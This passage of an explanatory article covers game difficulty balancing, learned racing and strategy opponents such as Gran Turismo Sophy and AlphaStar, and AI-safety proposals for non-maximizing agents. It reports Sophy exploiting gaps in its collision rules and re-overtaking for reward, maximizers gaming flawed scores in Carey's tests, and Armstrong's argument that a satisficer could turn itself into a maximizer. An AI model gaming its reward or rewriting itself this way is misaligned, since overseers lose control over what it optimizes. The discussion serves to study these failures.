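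This is the clearest evidence in favour of hiding help. However, the researchers compared whole methods of balancing, so visibility may not have been the only difference between them. It also matters that hidden balancing didn't change the winner. The weaker dancer had a more respectable defeat, and the stronger one lost only part of the margin. Secret help that decides the match, like the newcomers' bonus in *Gears of War*, is harder to defend.

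Experiments with shooters have found more support for disclosure. These games usually help players with aim assistance, such as bullet magnetism, which bends a shot towards a target it would otherwise narrowly miss. In 2016 Ansgar Depping and colleagues studied how knowing about such help affects players in a multiplayer shooter. Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues (2024), in *The Trick is to Stay Behind?*, count that study among several suggesting that disclosure needn't harm the experience and can make a game feel fairer, because players can adapt to the help. But they also cite evidence that weaker players who know about the help can lose self-esteem, motivation or a sense of achievement.

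*How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* (Sako, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on esports, or organised competitive gaming, that varied assistance and disclosure separately. Four players with upper-limb disabilities and five able-bodied players competed one-on-one in a shooter. The game could align a player's crosshair with the opponent, at one of three strengths based on the player's assessed skill.

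Without assistance, able-bodied players outscored disabled players by 556 points on average. Assistance cut the gap to between 282 and 344 points. Disabled players won three to five matches with it and at most one without it. Both groups rated the assisted matches fairer and more enjoyable.

Disclosure made no notable difference to the scores or the ratings. With nine players, only a very large effect would have stood out, so the interviews are more informative. Seven of the nine thought a game should disclose assistance. None of the disabled players felt a need to hide it. Able-bodied novices wanted to know because it would help them accept a defeat, while skilled able-bodied players didn't care, since they expected to win anyway.

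So most of these players wanted disclosure even though it didn't noticeably change how much they enjoyed the matches. A studio that measures only enjoyment would miss this preference. Players may want to know about help because they think they are entitled to know, just as a diner may want to know what is in a dish that tastes fine.

### Which kinds of visible help do players accept?

Players can know about two kinds of help and accept only one of them. Gonçalves and colleagues examined this with eight pairs of friends, who raced penguins down separate but identical ice tracks on a split screen. The pairs first raced without help and then tried seven ways of keeping the race close. The researchers described each one beforehand, and the game signalled it on the screen. Players then rated how much they enjoyed each method, how well it evened out the race and how fair it was:

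| Method | Who it affects | Enjoyment | Effectiveness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer obstacles | Player behind | 4.19 | 4.13 | 4.06 |
| More obstacles | Player ahead | 3.88 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Speed boost with a shield | Player behind | 4.19 | 4.25 | 3.69 |
| Wall with a narrow tunnel | Player ahead | 3.56 | 3.81 | 3.44 |
| Speed boost without a shield | Player behind | 2.69 | 2.63 | 3.13 |
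| Gate that opens after a delay | Player ahead | 3.50 | 3.94 | 3.00 |
| Forced handbrake | Player ahead | 2.88 | 3.75 | 2.56 |

Sixteen people gave these ratings, and they often disagreed, so small differences mean little. The interviews help explain the large ones. Most players preferred methods that left the result up to them. A player given fewer or more obstacles still has to steer around them, whereas the handbrake simply slowed the leader down. One player accepted that the game might make the race harder for the leader so that a friend could catch up, but objected to being slowed because the friend was doing badly.

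Players also wanted to stay in control. The gate and the handbrake both delayed the leader by a few seconds, but at the gate the player did the braking and could gain a little time by restarting at the right moment. The speed boost without a shield failed for a similar reason. It could come just before a tree, when the player did not want to speed up, and it sometimes caused a crash.

Methods that depend more on the player's skill make a win feel more deserved, but they give less help to less skilled players. The shielded boost was a reasonable compromise, though one player called it a cheat. It let players ignore obstacles for a few seconds and then left them to race normally, so a comeback was possible but not guaranteed.

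A few players rejected all balancing during a race. One said *Mario Kart* wasn't competitive at all, because it rewards those behind and handicaps those ahead. Players also disagreed about secrecy. One wanted the help to be too subtle to notice, to avoid arguments about who was getting the boost. Another thought hiding it was bad. Every method in the study was visible, so the study can't show whether players enjoy hidden help more than visible help.

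### Why do the results differ?

Who gets the help explains much of the apparent conflict. In *Nightmares*, everyone with the adaptive clock played under the same rule, so knowing about it revealed nothing embarrassing. In a contest between two people, disclosure can single one of them out as weaker. One player in a study by Gonçalves and colleagues said he would feel bad if he knew he was on "easy mode".

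But the disabled players in Sako's experiment had no wish to hide their assistance. Their opponents may already have known that they found the controls difficult, in which case disclosure revealed little. The assistance also let them win matches they would otherwise have lost, whereas the hidden balancing in the dance game narrowed defeats without changing the winner. A dancer who loses narrowly can be pleased with the score, but less so if they know they had help. This explanation would fit both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

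Disclosure can also affect the opponent. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, Depping's study describes a bias in which players credit themselves for wins and blame losses on something outside themselves. Disclosed help gives a losing opponent something to blame, which is roughly what the able-bodied novices in Sako's experiment asked for, but it also gives the winner a reason to doubt the win. The same announcement can therefore comfort one player and disappoint the other, so a study that reports only an average may show no effect.

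Sako and colleagues showed recordings of the matches to 29 spectators, 17 of whom had disabilities. The spectators also found assisted matches fairer and more enjoyable. Able-bodied spectators judged unassisted matches more harshly than disabled spectators did, possibly because they assumed that disabled players must need assistance.

Some forms of help are visible to only one player. In the thesis *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games* (Vicencio-Moreira, 2016), aim assistance alone didn't make matches closer in a realistic game. One method that worked added extra damage and an icon showing where the opponent was. A player who gets such an icon can hardly miss it, but the opponent sees nothing unusual. Keeping quiet about this help hides it only from the stronger player, so it doesn't spare the weaker one any embarrassment.

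Finally, disclosure makes it easier to exploit the help, as *Mario Kart* players do when they drop back for better items. In the penguin races, one player realised that the handbrake wouldn't affect someone who stayed behind, so they slowed down a little and won. Suppose the brake sets a driver back three seconds and applies to anyone who leads by more than two seconds. Near the finish, a driver who pulled four seconds ahead would end up leading by one second, but would win by 1.9 seconds if they held their lead there.

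Telling players about an adjustment therefore changes how it works as well as how they feel about it. The risk that players will exploit the help is greatest when it depends on something they can easily change during the match, such as their position. Sako's game set its assistance by assessed skill, so a player would have had to perform badly in the assessment to get more help. A fixed head start is safer still, because nothing a player does after the start can affect it.

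*Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games*, a review of ten experiments, distinguishes handicaps by which player still gets to play the normal game. Hidden aim assistance changes the game for the weaker player, and a limit on abilities changes it for the stronger one. A score handicap lets both play normally and is also easy to announce before the match, as in golf. But players may find it unsatisfying, because research cited by Gonçalves and colleagues found that people preferred help that still depended on their own actions to a direct change in the score.

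### Letting players choose

A studio could avoid much of this by letting players set the difficulty themselves. *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of setting it in a game about a flying bird. Players could pick from a menu, choose a stronger or weaker jetpack boost at the start of a round, or leave the adjustment to the program. Forty people tried all three in one-minute rounds.

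Players felt more autonomous, or in charge of what they did, when they chose a boost than when the program adjusted the game (3.07 against 2.68 on a five-point scale). Their enjoyment was nearly the same with the boost (3.34), the menu (3.38) and automatic adjustment (3.30). In a second experiment, 18 people played a version of the game *fl0w*. This time they felt more autonomous with the menu than with automatic adjustment, and the experiment again found no difference in enjoyment.

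In the interviews after the first experiment, three-quarters of participants said they liked being able to change the settings. Yet nine people spoke well of automatic adjustment and only six badly, and when participants ranked the three versions, there was no clear favourite. So people say they want a choice, and feel freer when they have one, but having it doesn't seem to make them enjoy a short casual game more. Choice may matter more over time, given the earlier finding that people played a maths game longest at a moderate difficulty only if they had chosen it.

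The way a game offers the choice also affects the player's experience. In *fl0w*, players changed the difficulty either through a menu or by steering a small creature towards special pieces of food. Chasing the food took more effort and caused more frustration than letting the program adjust the game.

Asking for help in front of a friend can also be embarrassing. Gonçalves and colleagues report earlier research in which players suggested that this embarrassment might make them prefer to let the game decide. A menu that both players agree on before the match would give them a choice without making either ask for help during play.

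### Being told first and finding out later

In nearly all the experiments that favour disclosure, people learned about the adjustment before they played. They could decide how much a win would mean to them, change their tactics or, in principle, decline to play. Someone who learns about the help afterwards can only reconsider what has already happened, and a win that felt earned may no longer feel that way.

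A little evidence suggests that players can accept an adjustment once they know about it. In *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play*, Scott Bateman and colleagues tested three kinds of aim assistance in a shooting-gallery game for people of different skill. Two of them, the area cursor and target gravity, significantly narrowed the gap in scores. An area cursor counts a shot as a hit if the target is anywhere inside a wide circle, and target gravity pulls the cursor towards the target. Less skilled players had more fun when the help made them more competitive, and when they later learned about it, they still thought it was good for playing in a group.

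These players had benefited from the adjustment, and they learned about it in a study where nothing was at stake. An opponent who lost ground because of it is more likely to object. A player who has relied on hidden help for months also has more to reconsider than someone who has just left a shooting gallery. Denisova and Cairns suggested after their 2015 experiment that people who became aware of an adaptation over repeated play might feel "short changed".

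A better test would give four groups of players the same help for a few weeks. The researchers would tell one group at the start and another halfway through, let a third find out from other players, and leave the fourth uninformed. They could then compare how many people in each group kept playing and how many still trusted the game's other numbers. A studio could easily run this test, but it would have to be willing to reveal the adjustment publicly.

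### Does the law require disclosure?

European Union law requires some disclosure, but mostly of whether an opponent is an AI, not of how it plays. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

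The article has no exemption for games. In *Civilization*, it is obvious that a computer runs the rival empires. But the duty could apply in an online match where a bot with a human-sounding name plays among real people, because it is not obvious that the bot is a computer.

Whether a bot counts as an AI system under the Act depends largely on how it works. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A bot that learned to play from human matches would probably qualify. A studio could argue that a bot with hand-written rules does not, although players might be equally deceived by it.

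Even where the duty in Article 50 applies, a studio can meet it by labelling the bot. The article doesn't require the studio to reveal that the bot misses on purpose, that a player's bullets bend towards their targets, or that the match became easier after two defeats.

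## How are learned opponents made beatable and fair?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. An opponent trained this way has no hand-written rules for aiming or overtaking that a developer could edit to weaken it. To restrain it, the developer has to change the reward, limit what the program can see and control, or choose which stage of its training to release.

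The best-documented case is Gran Turismo Sophy, a computer driver for Sony's realistic racing series *Gran Turismo*. Sony AI, a research company within Sony, built it with the game's studio, Polyphony Digital. They first aimed to beat the best human players, and later made Sophy an opponent for other players too.

### What Sophy's reward paid for

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe the original version. Ten times a second, Sophy chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. After each choice it received a weighted sum of several amounts:

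reward = progress + passing − penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls, sliding and touching other cars

Progress was the distance gained along the centre of the track. Within a day or two of practising alone, Sophy was faster than 95 percent of the human players in the comparison data. After at least nine more days, its average lap on one track was about as fast as the best lap recorded by any of more than 17,700 people.

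A reward for progress alone didn't make Sophy try to overtake. If Sophy caught a fast car, it could follow that car and collect almost as much reward as it would by passing, without risking a crash. The team therefore added a passing reward for every metre Sophy gained on a nearby car, and an equal penalty for every metre it lost.

The subtraction stops Sophy from gaining points by overtaking the same rival repeatedly. Suppose Sophy goes from 10 metres behind a rival to 10 metres ahead, which earns 20 points. If falling back lost no points, Sophy could let the rival past and overtake again for another 20. Top Gear's *Artificial intelligence might doom us, but it's making racing games better* (2023) reports that Sophy did something like this at one point in its development. When gains and losses count equally, falling back loses the same 20 points that Sophy earns by overtaking again.

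### Why good conduct was hard to specify

Human judges called stewards decide which collisions deserve a penalty. They accept some light contact, and they consider who caused a collision and how it affected the cars involved. The only collision information Sophy received from the game was that it had touched another car.

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the team's attempt to turn the stewards' judgment into a reward. The team first penalised Sophy for every collision, whoever was to blame. Sophy became too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. With a very large penalty, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove alone.

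The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that Sophy caused. It had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so it wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version left some kind of collision unpunished, and Sophy learned to exploit those collisions. Just over a week before the first public match, Polyphony's own drivers found that Sophy was shoving cars aside and blocking them, and warned that stewards would disqualify it.

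The version that worked combined three penalties:

- A small one for any contact, regardless of fault.
- One for running into the car in front, which grew with the square of the difference in speed. Hitting a car while travelling 10 metres a second faster cost 25 times as much as hitting it at a difference of 2.
- On the fastest track only, an extra one for contact that was probably Sophy's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

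The first penalty is unfair to Sophy, since it applies even when another driver hits its car. But it also means that every collision is penalized, so a mistake in the rules about blame matters less. Sophy behaved better under this crude rule than when the researchers tried to copy the stewards more exactly. They ran into the same problem when they prepared Sophy for ordinary players. In Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024), researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the more precisely they defined a collision, the more aggressive Sophy became.

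Even so, a penalty doesn't rule out nudging. If a nudge loses Sophy 5 points but gains it a pass worth 20, a program that maximizes its total will nudge. The developers have to set the penalty high enough to prevent that, but low enough that Sophy keeps racing.

Sophy's conduct also depended on its training opponents. Human drivers may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and a version trained only against copies of itself would run into the back of them. Versions trained only against the game's older, hand-written drivers caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. The team settled on training against a mixture of the older drivers and well-behaved earlier versions of Sophy.

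Finally, people chose which version would race. Sophy's skills kept fluctuating late in training, so one saved version might be better at overtaking and the next better at a tight series of corners. A committee compared the versions on speed and collisions, watched videos, and consulted test drivers. At this stage the team applied much of the judgment it couldn't write into the reward.

### Two matches against champions

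In July 2021, four Sophy cars raced four of the best Japanese players on three tracks. Sophy won two of the races, but the humans won on team points, 86 to 70. Stewards gave Sophy two collision penalties and a warning, and gave the humans one penalty.

Sony AI's managers have given two explanations for the defeat. Michael Spranger told Digital Trends (*Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*) that Sophy had gone from too aggressive to too timid. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) attributes the defeat to Sophy's tactics among several cars at high speed. Both may be right, since a car that gives way too readily will do worst when surrounded by other cars.

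In October, after more changes to its training, Sophy won the rematch by 104 to 52, out of a possible 116. On the last track, one Sophy car hit a human driver's car in the first set of corners, slid off and fell to last place, then came back to win. Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact in that race, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Two events are too few to compare the sides' sportsmanship precisely, but Sophy's was at least in the same range as that of champions under pressure.

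### AlphaStar's fifty actions in five seconds

Whether a match between a person and a program is fair also depends on what each can see and how fast each can act. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, faced a long argument about this over AlphaStar. The program learned the war game *StarCraft II* partly by imitating human games and partly by reinforcement learning. In December 2018, it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, each by five games to none.

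DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either human opponent. But the program could see everything its units saw across the whole map at once, while a human has to move a camera and sees one screen at a time. Players also objected that the average hid what happened in battles.

Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, told players on Reddit which caps AlphaStar had observed. They allowed more speed over short periods than over long ones:

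| Period | Highest rate allowed, per minute | Actions that fit in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

A few seconds can decide a battle in *StarCraft II*. Under these caps, AlphaStar could save its actions during quiet moments and then use 50 in five seconds, or even in two, a rate of 1,500 a minute. Professionals also reach very high rates, but many of their actions are repeated clicks that change nothing. In one game against MaNa, AlphaStar attacked from several sides with units that can teleport short distances, and pulled the damaged ones out of danger one by one. Viewers saw control that no human could match, and many concluded that AlphaStar had won through speed rather than better strategy.

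DeepMind tightened the limits. In January 2019, a version that had to move a camera lost to MaNa, although it had trained only briefly and this was a single game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes the final version, which used a camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. That is less than half the earlier allowance, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable. Playing anonymously online, the final version still ranked above 99.8 percent of active players.

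TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the limits, thought the new version felt fair. Others were not persuaded. A cap on the number of actions does not limit their accuracy, so a program that never misclicks can do more with 22 actions than a person can. The new version could also still select its own units when they were off the screen.

Sophy's designers avoided the problem of bursts by limiting it to a steady ten decisions a second, while human players' steering wheels and pedals register 60 times a second. But Sophy also had advantages, such as knowing the exact position of cars behind it and responding within about 30 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for a professional athlete. Wurman and colleagues retrained Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds to test how much its quick reactions mattered, and all three versions still lapped faster than any human.

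A later system removed more of the information advantage. The driver in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) races using a camera view and measurements of its own car's motion, without exact positions. According to Sony AI, it won consistently on all three test tracks, even from the back of a field of 20. The researchers had picked a version that spent less time in contact with other cars than the worst human they had observed, but it still spent more time in contact than the human champion did.

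Limits like these make a match fairer without making it winnable. A player who loses to the slower-reacting version of Sophy has less reason to call the loss unfair.

### Making a champion beatable

Sony released Sophy to players of *Gran Turismo 7* in February 2023, for a little over a month. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023) explains that players could choose a beginner, intermediate or expert race. In each, they raced against four Sophy cars of differing performance and always had a better car. Players who wanted an even contest could race a single Sophy in an equal car.

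In an invented example, a player needs 104 seconds for a lap that Sophy drives in 100 in an equal car. Giving the player a car that is 5 seconds a lap faster would put them 1 second ahead per lap. Sophy would gain in the corners and the player on the straights, so they might pass each other often. If the player then learned to drive 2 seconds a lap faster, their lead over five laps would grow from 5 seconds to 15. Rubber-banding would take away most of that improvement, but a fixed difference between cars lets the player keep it. Players can also see the advantage in the cars they are driving.

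Polyphony also wanted Sophy to set an example. In its matches against champions, Sophy had sometimes put two wheels on the grass, which the rules allowed but a real racing driver would avoid. The developers told Digital Trends they had changed its training to keep it between the lines.

Devlic says the team was also able to bring Sophy's superhuman driving closer to the level of average players after changing the number of opponents and the starting positions in training and adjusting the rewards for sportsmanship. She gives no figures for how much slower Sophy became.

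In one experiment, the developers encouraged Sophy to control its tyres' slip in different ways. At an extreme setting, Sophy slowed down by drifting and spinning through full circles as it moved along the track. It was easier to beat but no use as a rival. The developers liked the behaviour enough to train it deliberately for an exhibition.

Since then, Sony has put Sophy into more of the game and given players more control over it:

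| Release | Where players can race it | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|
| First release, February 2023 | Four pairings of car and track | Three levels, or one-on-one in equal cars |
| Sophy 2.0, November 2023 | 340 cars, nine tracks | Many more cars and tracks |
| Sophy 2.1, March 2025 | Custom races on 19 tracks | Sophy's cars, parts and tuning, and how fast tyres and fuel run out |
| Sophy 3.0, December 2025 | 50 races in the paid Power Pack | One of three cars for each race |

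Gran Turismo's official site describes version 2.0 of Sophy, and an announcement by Sony AI (2025) describes version 2.1. In a custom race, players can now handicap Sophy by giving it a worse car. In the Power Pack, players simply choose a fast, middling or slow car for themselves, and earn more in-game money by winning in a slower one, according to Driven Car Guide's *Game review*. The game marks the harder choices with one or two chilli peppers, and DG Edge's *Gran Turismo 7* calls the two-pepper races extremely difficult.

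Players disagreed about how difficult Sophy 3.0 was to beat. In the forum thread *GT7 Power Pack AI Too Easy?*, gtrotary reported qualifying several seconds ahead of second place without practice, whichever car they chose. They found Sophy 3.0 slower and less aggressive than the top setting in custom races. A player with a low driver rating replied that they couldn't call the races too easy. Both accounts could be accurate, because the three cars suit only a limited range of ability, and a driver several seconds a lap faster than the field will win in any of them.

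Polyphony is about to extend that range. Gran Turismo's *Free Spec IV Gets a Major Update* (2026) announces a new Power Pack difficulty level for advanced players and the "next evolution" of Sophy. The update also adds a mode for families and a race that assigns cars by chance. Nelva's *Gran Turismo 7 Reveals Spec IV Part 2 Update and More* (2026) gives the release date as December 10, 2026.

Sony AI describes players' response to Sophy as strongly supportive, but it has published far more about lap times and collisions than about enjoyment. The commercial releases show that a studio can turn a superhuman driver into an opponent that people can beat, but not how much more fun that opponent is than the drivers it replaced.

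### Shukai, a sparring partner in *Naruto Mobile*

Tencent, the Chinese games company, put a learned opponent called Shukai into *Naruto Mobile*, a fighting game with more than 100 million registered users. Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* (2024). DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with large neural networks.

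The game has many characters with different attacks, and training against all of them would be slow. The developers trained Shukai on only 13 percent of the characters and described each fight to it using general quantities that apply to any character. They also trained several kinds of agent against one another so that Shukai would face a variety of styles.

They then added rewards to make it behave more as human players expect. An agent rewarded only for winning has no incentive to give its opponent an interesting fight, and could land one hit and then run away until time ran out. Rewards for conduct address this during training, much as the collision penalties did for Sophy.

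Zhang and colleagues report that Shukai fought consistently well with every character, including those it had never trained on, and that their method needed 22 percent less practice data. Both results are useful to a studio that regularly adds characters, but they don't measure whether the extra rewards made Shukai more enjoyable to fight.

Researchers have since looked at enjoyment more directly. *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) combines learned fighters with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The language model picks which fighter a person should face but doesn't control the fight. This makes sense because a language model is usually too slow to choose a punch within a fraction of a second but has plenty of time between rounds. The system is a research project, not part of a commercial game.

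### Weaken it afterwards, or train it for a good match?

Sophy's developers trained it to race considerately, then took away most of its advantage by giving it slower cars. This order is practical because good conduct affects every decision near another car, so it is hard to add to a finished agent. A slower car makes the agent easier to beat without changing its judgment.

Using a single agent in cars of different speeds also reduces testing, because a separately trained agent for each difficulty level would need its own round of tests. Checking every car on every track by hand could have taken Polyphony hundreds of hours, so Sony AI ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations at once before releasing version 2.0.

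A studio could also get a weaker opponent, without extra training, by releasing a version from an earlier stage of training. Sophy could drive round a track after a few hours and needed more than a week to reach its best, so there were plenty of slower versions to choose from. But a half-trained agent may be slow because it brakes at odd moments or loses control in traffic, and it may not have learned to leave other cars room. The studio would have to check each version's conduct as well as its lap times.

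Developers can also adjust a finished agent's driving. Sony AI describes a method, Residual-MPPI, that adds a planning program on top of Sophy. It can make Sophy drive more conservatively after as few as 100 laps of additional data, compared with 80,000 laps for an earlier method.

The alternative is to make a good match the goal from the beginning. The human-imitating chess engines do this indirectly, by learning to play like people of a given rating. *Unity* (2018), a paper about a widely used set of tools for making games, suggests a reward based on both how well the agent plays and how many more games the person is likely to play against it. An agent that always won would lose reward because people would stop playing against it.

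But that reward has the same flaw as the one EA used in its puzzle game, because an agent could increase it by keeping people frustrated enough to want revenge. A reward for close finishes would encourage agents to brake on the final straight, and Sophy's spinning shows that training can produce even stranger behavior.

Training an opponent to suit people is also difficult because reinforcement learning takes far more games than human testers can play. Sophy, for example, accumulated more than 45,000 hours of driving. The agent must therefore practice mostly against simulated people, and a match that suits them may not suit real players.

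*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) shows one way of handling this for a teammate instead of an opponent. The researchers took a strong agent for *Honor of Kings*, a team battle game, and retrained it to help people reach their own goals, using a program that imitates human players as a stand-in. They then tested the agent with real people.

They compared two rewards. The first added the human's success to the agent's goal. The second counted only the human's gain, meaning how much better the person did than they would have without the agent's help. If a player who normally scores 5 points scores 7 with the agent's help, the first reward counts all 7 points and the second counts 2.

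Writing such rewards is getting easier. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used language models to write them from a short description of the desired driving. The rewards covered much the same categories as those Sophy's designers wrote: progress, passing, collisions and leaving the track. According to Sony AI, the resulting drivers were competitive with Sophy. A studio could use the same method to try dozens of definitions of a good race, but it would still need people to race against the results. Polyphony's testers did this with Sophy and found that it pushed them off the road.

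## Do these opponents show how to specify an AI that does not maximize?

Sony's penalties made Sophy a more considerate racer, but it was still a maximizer because it learned whatever driving earned the highest total score. AI safety researchers have proposed agents designed to stop short of the highest score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains why with an example from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. A maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

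Three of these proposals are precise enough to apply to a racing opponent: the satisficer, the quantilizer and the aspiration-based agent. Their inventors were not writing about commercial games, but we can compare the proposals by applying each one to a computer-driven car that is supposed to give the player a close race.

### Any option above the threshold

A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a set threshold. Suppose the car has to finish within two seconds of the player, and its program has found three plans:

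| Plan | Expected gap at the finish |
|---|---|
| Race cleanly in a slightly slower car | 1.5 seconds |
| Block the player on every straight | 1.0 second |
| Ram the player, then wait | 0.2 seconds |

A maximizer trying to make the gap as small as possible would ram the player. The satisficer could choose any of the three plans, because all of them meet the threshold. If its program examines clean racing first, it will race cleanly, but only because of the search order. The threshold removes the reason to prefer ramming but still allows it.

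Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, raised a more worrying possibility, which concerns programs that can rewrite themselves:

1. A satisficer needs a plan whose expected score reaches the threshold.
2. A maximizer with the same scoring rule does at least as well on average, because it always takes the option with the highest expected score.
3. If a complicated plan would reach the threshold, the satisficer can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the details to its new self.
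4. For a program that can easily rewrite itself, this may be the simpler route.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers ban every version of this trick.

A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

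Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it wouldn't avoid becoming a maximizer either, since that would also be acceptable.

Another objection is that the argument depends on what the designer caps. Armstrong's satisficer has a cap on its expected score, so it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million paperclips, which averages 10 paperclips. If the designer instead caps the number of paperclips that count at 9, the same gamble is worth almost nothing. Armstrong replies that this second agent is a maximizer with a bounded score.

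A bounded score can still justify unlimited effort. Suppose the car gets one point for finishing within two seconds of the player and nothing otherwise. If clean racing succeeds 95 percent of the time and boxing the player in succeeds 99 percent of the time, a maximizer will box the player in. In Armstrong's version of this problem, an agent keeps recounting the paperclips it has already made.

A racing program can't rewrite itself, so Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But one reader pointed out that a satisficer could also reach its goal by building a maximizing helper, which might keep going after the goal was met. This is more relevant to an AI that can write and run other programs.

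### Choosing from good human laps

Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. A racing version would work like this:

1. Record a large number of laps by human drivers.
2. Rank them by lap time, or by whatever else the designer wants.
3. Keep the best fraction, *q*.
4. Pick one of the remaining laps at random and drive it.

With *q* = 0.1, the car picks from the fastest tenth. With *q* = 1, it imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to things people have done.

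Because the quantilizer chooses at random among the fastest laps, no lap becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among the human drivers. Suppose people ram another car on 1 percent of laps. Even if all of those laps are among the fastest tenth, they make up only 10 percent of that tenth, so the quantilizer rams on at most 10 percent of its laps. If all hidden effects are harmful or neutral, the expected harm is also at most 1/*q* times the human level.

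Here is how the choice of *q* trades speed against safety, if human lap times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 2:

| *q* | Average lap | Most laps that could involve ramming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 seconds | 1% |
| 0.5 | 98.4 seconds | 2% |
| 0.1 | 96.5 seconds | 10% |
| 0.01 | 94.7 seconds | 100% |

These are worst cases. The rate stays at about 1 percent for any *q* if ramming is unrelated to speed, but a demanding quantilizer offers no protection if the fastest laps are fast because of ramming.

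Unlike the rules about blame in Sophy's reward, a quantilizer's guarantee limits harms such as ramming without the designer having to define them, provided they are rare in the recordings. In chess, a human-imitating engine such as Maia could supply the trusted behaviour. A quantilizer built on Maia would choose among the better moves that people of a given rating play.

Choosing from the best tenth of human behaviour wouldn't by itself make the opponent beatable, because it would play better than the average human. A designer who wanted a close race could instead rank the recorded laps by how close their times were to the player's usual time.

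### When the guarantee weakens

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. Carey divides an agent's true performance into an observable score and a hidden part that the designer failed to specify. The simple 1/*q* limit applies when the hidden part is never positive. If it can be positive, hidden benefits in the human recordings can mask hidden harms.

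In an invented example, a clean lap has a hidden value of 0.5 points, because it is pleasant to race against, and a lap with ramming has a hidden value of −50. If 1 percent of human laps include ramming, the average human lap has a hidden value of −0.005 points, which looks almost harmless. If all the ramming is in the fastest tenth of laps, the average for that tenth is −4.55, about 900 times as bad.

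Carey's more general limit covers this case:

hidden loss ≤ *k* ÷ *q* + *c* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

Here *k* is the average hidden loss in the human recordings and *c* is the largest hidden benefit that any action can have. With *k* = 0.005, *c* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, the limit is 4.55. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

It also matters how much of a race the quantilizer picks at once. Suppose a car breaks down only if a rival rams it on three laps in a row. If a human driver has an independent 1 percent chance of ramming it on each lap, the car breaks down in one three-lap race in a million. A quantilizer that picks each lap separately, with *q* = 0.1, could cause a breakdown in one race in a thousand. If it picked whole recorded races instead, it could cause one in at most one race in 100,000, but the designer would need recordings of very many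 races.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving each agent a score that only roughly matched the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finish line quickly, but its score measured how far to the right it was. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forward and stay upright, but its score measured how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a program can get a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey treated this as behaviour the designer didn't want.

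The maximizers exploited the flawed scores in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better at the real aims. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory guaranteed their performance.

The theory assumes that the quantilizer samples perfectly from human behaviour, but Carey's quantilizer had to learn that behaviour from recordings. It had only 380 recorded games of pinball, so the best tenth contained 38. A racing studio could easily collect more, but the best recordings will always be scarcer than ordinary ones.

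### Aiming for a set result

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) defines an aspiration-based agent's goal as a set of acceptable average results. The agent neither maximizes a score nor merely clears a threshold.

One of their examples is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Buying six apples and four oranges for eight euros fully meets the goal, and haggling the price down to seven would not meet it any better.

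For the racing car, the goal could be to finish an average of one second ahead of the player. Before each corner, the program would do the following:

1. For each possible move, it calculates the range of average finishing gaps that it could still achieve afterwards.
2. If a move's range includes the target, it can make that move.
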